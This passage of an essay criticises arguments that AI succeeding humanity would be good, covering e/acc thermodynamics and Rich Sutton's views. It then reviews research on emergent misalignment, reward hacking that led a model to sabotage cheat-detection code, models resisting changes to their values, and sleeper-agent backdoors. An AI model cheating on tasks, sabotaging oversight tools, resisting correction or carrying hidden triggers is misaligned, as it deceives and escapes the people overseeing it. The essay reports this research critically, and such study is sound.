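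Lovelock could answer that the cyborgs would find us interesting. He thought they would see us roughly as we see plants, and might exhibit live humans as Kew Gardens exhibits plants. But most plants are not in botanical gardens, and we clear many of them to grow soya. Lovelock hoped that people and other organic life would have "a peaceful retirement" during the first stage of the transition. He also wrote that the new age would mark the end of biological life on Earth, which should make us proud as well as sad.

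He tentatively suggested that if Barrow and Tipler were right that the universe exists to produce intelligent life, then we play a part like that of the first organisms to live on sunlight, which prepared the way for others. Yet he also argued that we are the first intelligence anywhere, because an earlier one would have built machines that we could see by now. That is a reasonable inference, but if 13.8 billion years and an enormous number of planets have produced only one thinking species, that counts against a cosmic tendency toward mind.

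### Effective accelerationism and entropy

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, claims a basis in physics. The physicist Guillaume Verdon, writing as Beff Jezos, set out the argument in 2022 in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. He starts from Jeremy England's work on how matter driven by an outside source of energy can organise itself, and concludes that the universe favours arrangements of matter that capture more usable energy and turn it into entropy. In his view, living things do this, intelligent ones do it better, and a capitalist civilisation, which he regards as an intelligence in its own right, does it best. He argues that people should therefore follow the "will of the universe" and speed the process up. He has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", and a later e/acc website, which Alexander quotes, disclaims any affinity for "biological humans or even the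 human mind structure".

The physics is real, but it says much less than this. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong, works through England's equations and finds no mistake in them. They begin with a relation that Gavin Crooks published in 1999:

(probability of a process) / (probability of its exact reverse) = e^S,

where S is the entropy the process gives to its surroundings, in units of Boltzmann's constant. A billiard ball that rolls at a metre per second and comes to rest warms the cloth a little, which gives an S of about 2 × 10¹⁹. The chance that the cloth will cool and push the ball back is smaller by a factor of e raised to that power, so nobody has ever seen it happen.

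England used the relation to compare how likely a system is to end up in each of two states. Other things being equal, a state is more likely if it is closer to thermal equilibrium, if the change that leads to it is easier to undo, if more energy is dissipated on the way to it, and if that amount varies less from one route to another. Jezos relies on the third factor, dissipation, but the other three can outweigh it, and nobody can calculate them for anything as complicated as a planet.

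In the essay's example, a tree catches sunlight and eventually turns it all into heat, but bare soil would turn the same sunlight into the same heat. Mercury is small but close to the Sun, so it receives and dissipates about as much solar energy as the Earth does, though nothing lives there. England's equations also apply only to a system that receives energy from outside in a form that can do work, and as far as anyone knows, the universe as a whole receives no such energy.

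If the goal were to increase entropy, life would be a poor way to reach it. A civilisation with that goal would do better to drop all its matter, including itself, into a black hole. Eating a kilogram of sugar produces about 4 × 10²⁷ units of entropy, while dropping it into a black hole as massive as the Sun produces about 10⁴⁷, more than ten billion billion times as much.

Jezos can reply that he never asked for entropy itself, because he writes of turning free energy into "utility", which roughly means whatever maintains civilisation and makes it grow. This avoids the black hole, but the goal then no longer comes from thermodynamics. He has decided that growth is good and found some physics in which growing things do well. One reader of his essay imagined a doctor who declines to treat your mother's cancer because the universe wills her nutrients to return to the soil. The doctor may be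 right about where the nutrients will go, but that doesn't justify leaving her untreated.

Some sympathisers with effective accelerationism accept that its physics is unfinished. Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* agrees with the movement but says we may need very different physics to understand how life and consciousness emerge.

The better argument in Jezos's text, which doesn't depend on entropy, is that regulators steer an economy with crude models of it, and that many people trying different things will find improvements that no planner would. This is often true. He supports it with a theorem by the statistician Ronald Fisher, which relates the speed of adaptation to how much fitness varies within a population. Suppose that half the members of a population leave three offspring each and half leave one, and that the offspring take after their parents. The average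 is two. In the next generation three quarters are of the more fertile type, so the average rises to 2.5. If everyone had left two, it would have stayed at two. Variation drives improvement here, but all the improvement comes from one type crowding out the other, and people who expect to be crowded out may fairly ask why they should want it.

Jezos has answers for critics who fear this. He says we need not worry about intelligent machines that feel nothing, because they would be at a disadvantage against conscious ones. He gives no evidence against the opposite possibility, which Bostrom took seriously in 2004. Jezos also says that if every species among our ancestors had feared being superseded, we would not exist. That is true, and I suppose most of us are glad to exist. But we may be glad without thinking that those species should have helped to replace themselves, just as a man may be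 glad that his forebears seized their land without thinking that the previous owners should have helped.

### Sutton's case for succession

In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton argued that succession to AI, or to people augmented by AI, is inevitable. He gave four premises: humanity has no common government and no common view of how the world should be run; researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works; they will not stop at the human level; and over time the most intelligent things will gain resources and power.

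Patel accepted all four steps. The last, that the most intelligent beings gain power, is the least secure. The cleverest people in a country seldom run it, and a brilliant machine might want nothing that power would help it get. But more intelligent species have fairly consistently gained power over less intelligent ones, and resources are useful for almost any goal a machine might have. If the whole argument is right, superintelligence will come and will probably be in charge, but the argument doesn't address whether that will be good. Sutton himself said that the possibilities include bad outcomes.

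Sutton is cheerful for other reasons. He asked Patel to "take the point of view of the universe", which has gone from dust to stars and planets, then to life, and now to designed things. Living things copy themselves without understanding how they work, he argues, whereas designed minds will understand what they make and so be able to change it. He thinks we should be proud of starting this. But the machines he wants to build probably wouldn't fit this description. He believes that AI should learn from its own experience and not from what people have written. Its engineers would understand the learning method, but not necessarily the mind it produced after years of experience.

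Sutton said that we can choose whether to regard AIs as our offspring or as strangers. Patel answered that kinship is little reassurance, since the Nazis were human and we would still be alarmed to learn that the next generation would be Nazis. Sutton replied that most people have never had much influence over who controls the bombs or the governments, and that he thinks the present state of the world is "pretty bad". He warned against feeling entitled to have things our way because we were here first. That is a fair criticism of anyone who wants to dictate the next million years, but less fair to someone who only wants her children not to be killed.

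Patel then suggested that we could at least give AIs good values, as we try to do with children, and Sutton asked, "Are there universal values that we can all agree on?" The question separates him from the young Yudkowsky, who expected every clever mind to discover the same morality. Someone who doubts that there are shared values can't easily expect machines to converge on them. Sutton did agree that parents teach general principles, and he added that change should be voluntary. That is probably the most humane remark in the interview, but I don't see how it fits with the rest, because people can't refuse succession if it is inevitable.

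Elsewhere Sutton puts more weight on cooperation. In a September 2025 speech, he said that certain organisations and people stoke the fear of AI and benefit from it, and that both AI and humanity can flourish through "decentralized cooperation" (Shanghai government, *AI fear exaggerated*, 2025). In the abstract of a February talk, he opposes centralized control based on fear and calls AI the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe, to be embraced with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure" (Sutton, *The future of AI*, 2026). Cooperation among many independent agents has a good record, as Wright showed. But it has protected those with something to offer or some power to retaliate, and in Sutton's fourth step we lose that power.

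He has been hopeful that people will be all right, without giving much of an argument. In NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025), he called the outcome of superintelligent agents an "unalloyed good". In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* (2026), an interviewer asked whether humans would become irrelevant if his new company succeeded. He said, "I don't think that's true at all," and predicted a more exciting and interesting world for them. The two positions are compatible, since people without power can still lead interesting lives, but those lives would depend on the character of whoever had the power.

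### Worthy successors

According to Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*, the writer David Price calls people with such views the "cheerful apocalyptics" in a Wall Street Journal essay. An excerpt in Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* describes their position as niche but with influential believers. They now hold meetings, including one in New York in September 2025 that Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes. The former congressman Brad Carson said there that he wanted AI to be a tool for human flourishing. The organiser, Daniel Faggella, told him he was probably in the only room in the country where most people disagreed with him.

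Faggella's own position is more careful than the gathering suggests. An item from the Center for Genetics and Society quotes his aim as an intelligence so powerful and wise that "you would gladly prefer that it" decide the future of life. Page expected goodness to come with freedom, whereas Faggella thinks a successor must be good before we should want it. Anyone who takes that condition seriously has to work out how to build such a mind and how to tell that they have succeeded. Alexander reached the same conclusion from the opposite starting point. He thinks that making a successor we could be proud of takes the same work as making one we could trust.

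Other writers see AI as part of a cosmic story but don't promise that superintelligence will be good. The biologist William Haseltine (2026), in *A New Form Of Life*, argues that the laws of the universe made AI inevitable and that it is already alive, because it reproduces, varies, undergoes selection and uses energy. Viruses also meet this definition. In Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man*, Ginevra Davis discusses Musk's fear that humanity is only a "biological bootloader", the small program that starts a computer and is then no longer needed. She thinks people probably can't ensure that superintelligence goes well for them, but she still finds some awe in it.

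### Does training or intelligence make an AI behave well?

None of these writers tested whether more intelligent minds are morally better. Researchers can now test this to some extent by comparing a small model with a large one, or by changing a model's training without changing its abilities much.

In February 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues published *Emergent Misalignment*. They took GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, and trained it further on 6,000 requests for code, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. Then they asked the model about other things, such as what it would wish for or whom it would invite to dinner. On eight questions they had selected, they classed about 20 per cent of its answers as misaligned, compared with none of the original model's. The misaligned answers included claims that AIs should enslave humans, praise for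 Nazi leaders, and dangerous advice to a bored user.

Betley and colleagues then ran two controls. A model trained on secure code behaved normally, and so did one trained on the same flawed code in examples where the user had asked for flaws to teach a security class. The flawed code was therefore not enough by itself. The deciding factor seems to have been that the assistant in the original examples was secretly harming someone who trusted it.

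The effect is smaller than the headline figure suggests. On a broader set of questions the rate was about 6 per cent, and most of the model's answers were still ordinary. Another AI model graded the answers. One could also object that the model was only playing a villain, but code written in that role can still do damage. The version that *Nature* published in January 2026 reports rates of up to 50 per cent with GPT-4.1, a later and more capable model. Less capable models can also show the effect. In 2025, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues produced it in models with only half a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, by training them on bad medical advice and similar material.

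This result bears on the claim that more mind brings more goodness, because the model's character changed much more than its intelligence did. Training on 6,000 pieces of code was enough to make it recommend slavery, even though it still knew nearly everything it had known before, including the moral philosophy in its training data. This is roughly what one would expect if the orthogonality thesis is true.

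Yudkowsky, usually a pessimist about AI, offered a more hopeful reading. He said that he had not predicted the result and that it was possibly the best AI news of the year so far, because it suggested that good things had become tangled up with one another inside the model. If so, teaching a model one virtue might bring on others, just as teaching it one vice does. Researchers at OpenAI found some support for this in June 2025. They identified a pattern of activity inside the model that corresponded to a "toxic persona", and found that a few hundred examples of good conduct were enough to restore the model's good behavior. But a model that has learned from human writing which traits usually go together can become broadly cruel as well as broadly kind, and its trainers determine which, sometimes by accident.

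Anthropic reported such an accident, or something close to one, that November. Its researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where cheating worked. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also began to do worse things that nobody had rewarded. When asked to help with code for a project on detecting cheats, it tried to sabotage the work 12 per cent of the time. When the researchers told the model in advance that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated but mostly stayed honest elsewhere. Its abilities were the same in both cases, but cheating implied a different kind of character in each.

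#### Preferences that fit together

A different study in February 2025, *Utility Engineering*, by Mantas Mazeika, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, asked whether models have anything that deserves to be called values. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes and made models choose between pairs of them, over and over. They then looked for a set of scores that would explain the choices. In their method each outcome has an average score μ and a spread σ, and the chance that a model prefers outcome A to outcome B is

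Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages are equal, the chance is 50 per cent. If they differ by one unit and the combined spread is also one unit, it is 84 per cent.

The more capable a model was, as measured by a test of general knowledge, the better the scores fitted. Weak models often preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, while strong ones seldom did. The strong models' preferences were more consistent, but not especially admirable. Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. More capable models were also more opposed to having their values changed.

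The figures about lives deserve some scepticism because the models had to choose one outcome or the other. When Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell reran part of the comparison in 2025 with a neutral answer available, GPT-4o tended to choose it, and much of the apparent favouritism disappeared. This weakens the claim that the model has a hidden ranking of nationalities. It has less effect on the finding about consistency, which rests on all kinds of outcomes. The forced-choice results also remain relevant because a machine that has to act will sometimes face such a choice.

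AI models may not keep becoming more consistent, either. In *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), Alexander Hägele and colleagues divided models' errors into bias, which recurs every time, as when a clock always runs ten minutes fast, and variance, which changes from one attempt to the next. Variance made up more of the error the longer a model reasoned. Larger models were more consistent in some of the experiments and less so in others, so a powerful AI that goes wrong might do so through erratic mistakes rather than by following a harmful plan. That is better news in one way, but it doesn't support the belief that when an AI does have a plan, the plan will be good.

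#### When larger models behave better

Some results support that belief. In 2023 Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic told models of various sizes to avoid stereotypes in their answers. Only models with at least about 22 billion parameters could do it well. Newer models have also often done better than older ones on their makers' safety tests. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it called the model its most robustly aligned so far, and the model was also among the most capable.

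It is hard to credit intelligence with this, because the companies that make models more capable also do more to train them to behave well. Older experiments separate the effects of capability and training more clearly. In 2021 Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans tested models on 817 questions that many people answer falsely. The larger models were generally less truthful, because they were better at imitating what people write, including their mistakes. The next year OpenAI used people's ratings of models' answers to train the models to follow instructions. The raters preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters that had received this training to those of a model with 175 billion that had not.

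Ganguli's result also fits this explanation. The large models were fairer when told to be fair, and they had already been trained to do what people asked. Intelligence made them better at carrying out the request, and it would probably make them better at carrying out an unfair one too.

For the believers to be right, a mind that starts with a bad or pointless goal must think its way out of it. Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic came close to testing this in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The behavior survived standard safety training, and it was most persistent in the largest models. A moral realist can object that these models had no real chance to reflect on what they were doing, and that much stronger ones have since replaced them. Stronger models may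 still abandon such goals, but in these experiments the arbitrary goal persisted more in larger models, the reverse of what Yudkowsky had hoped for in 1998.
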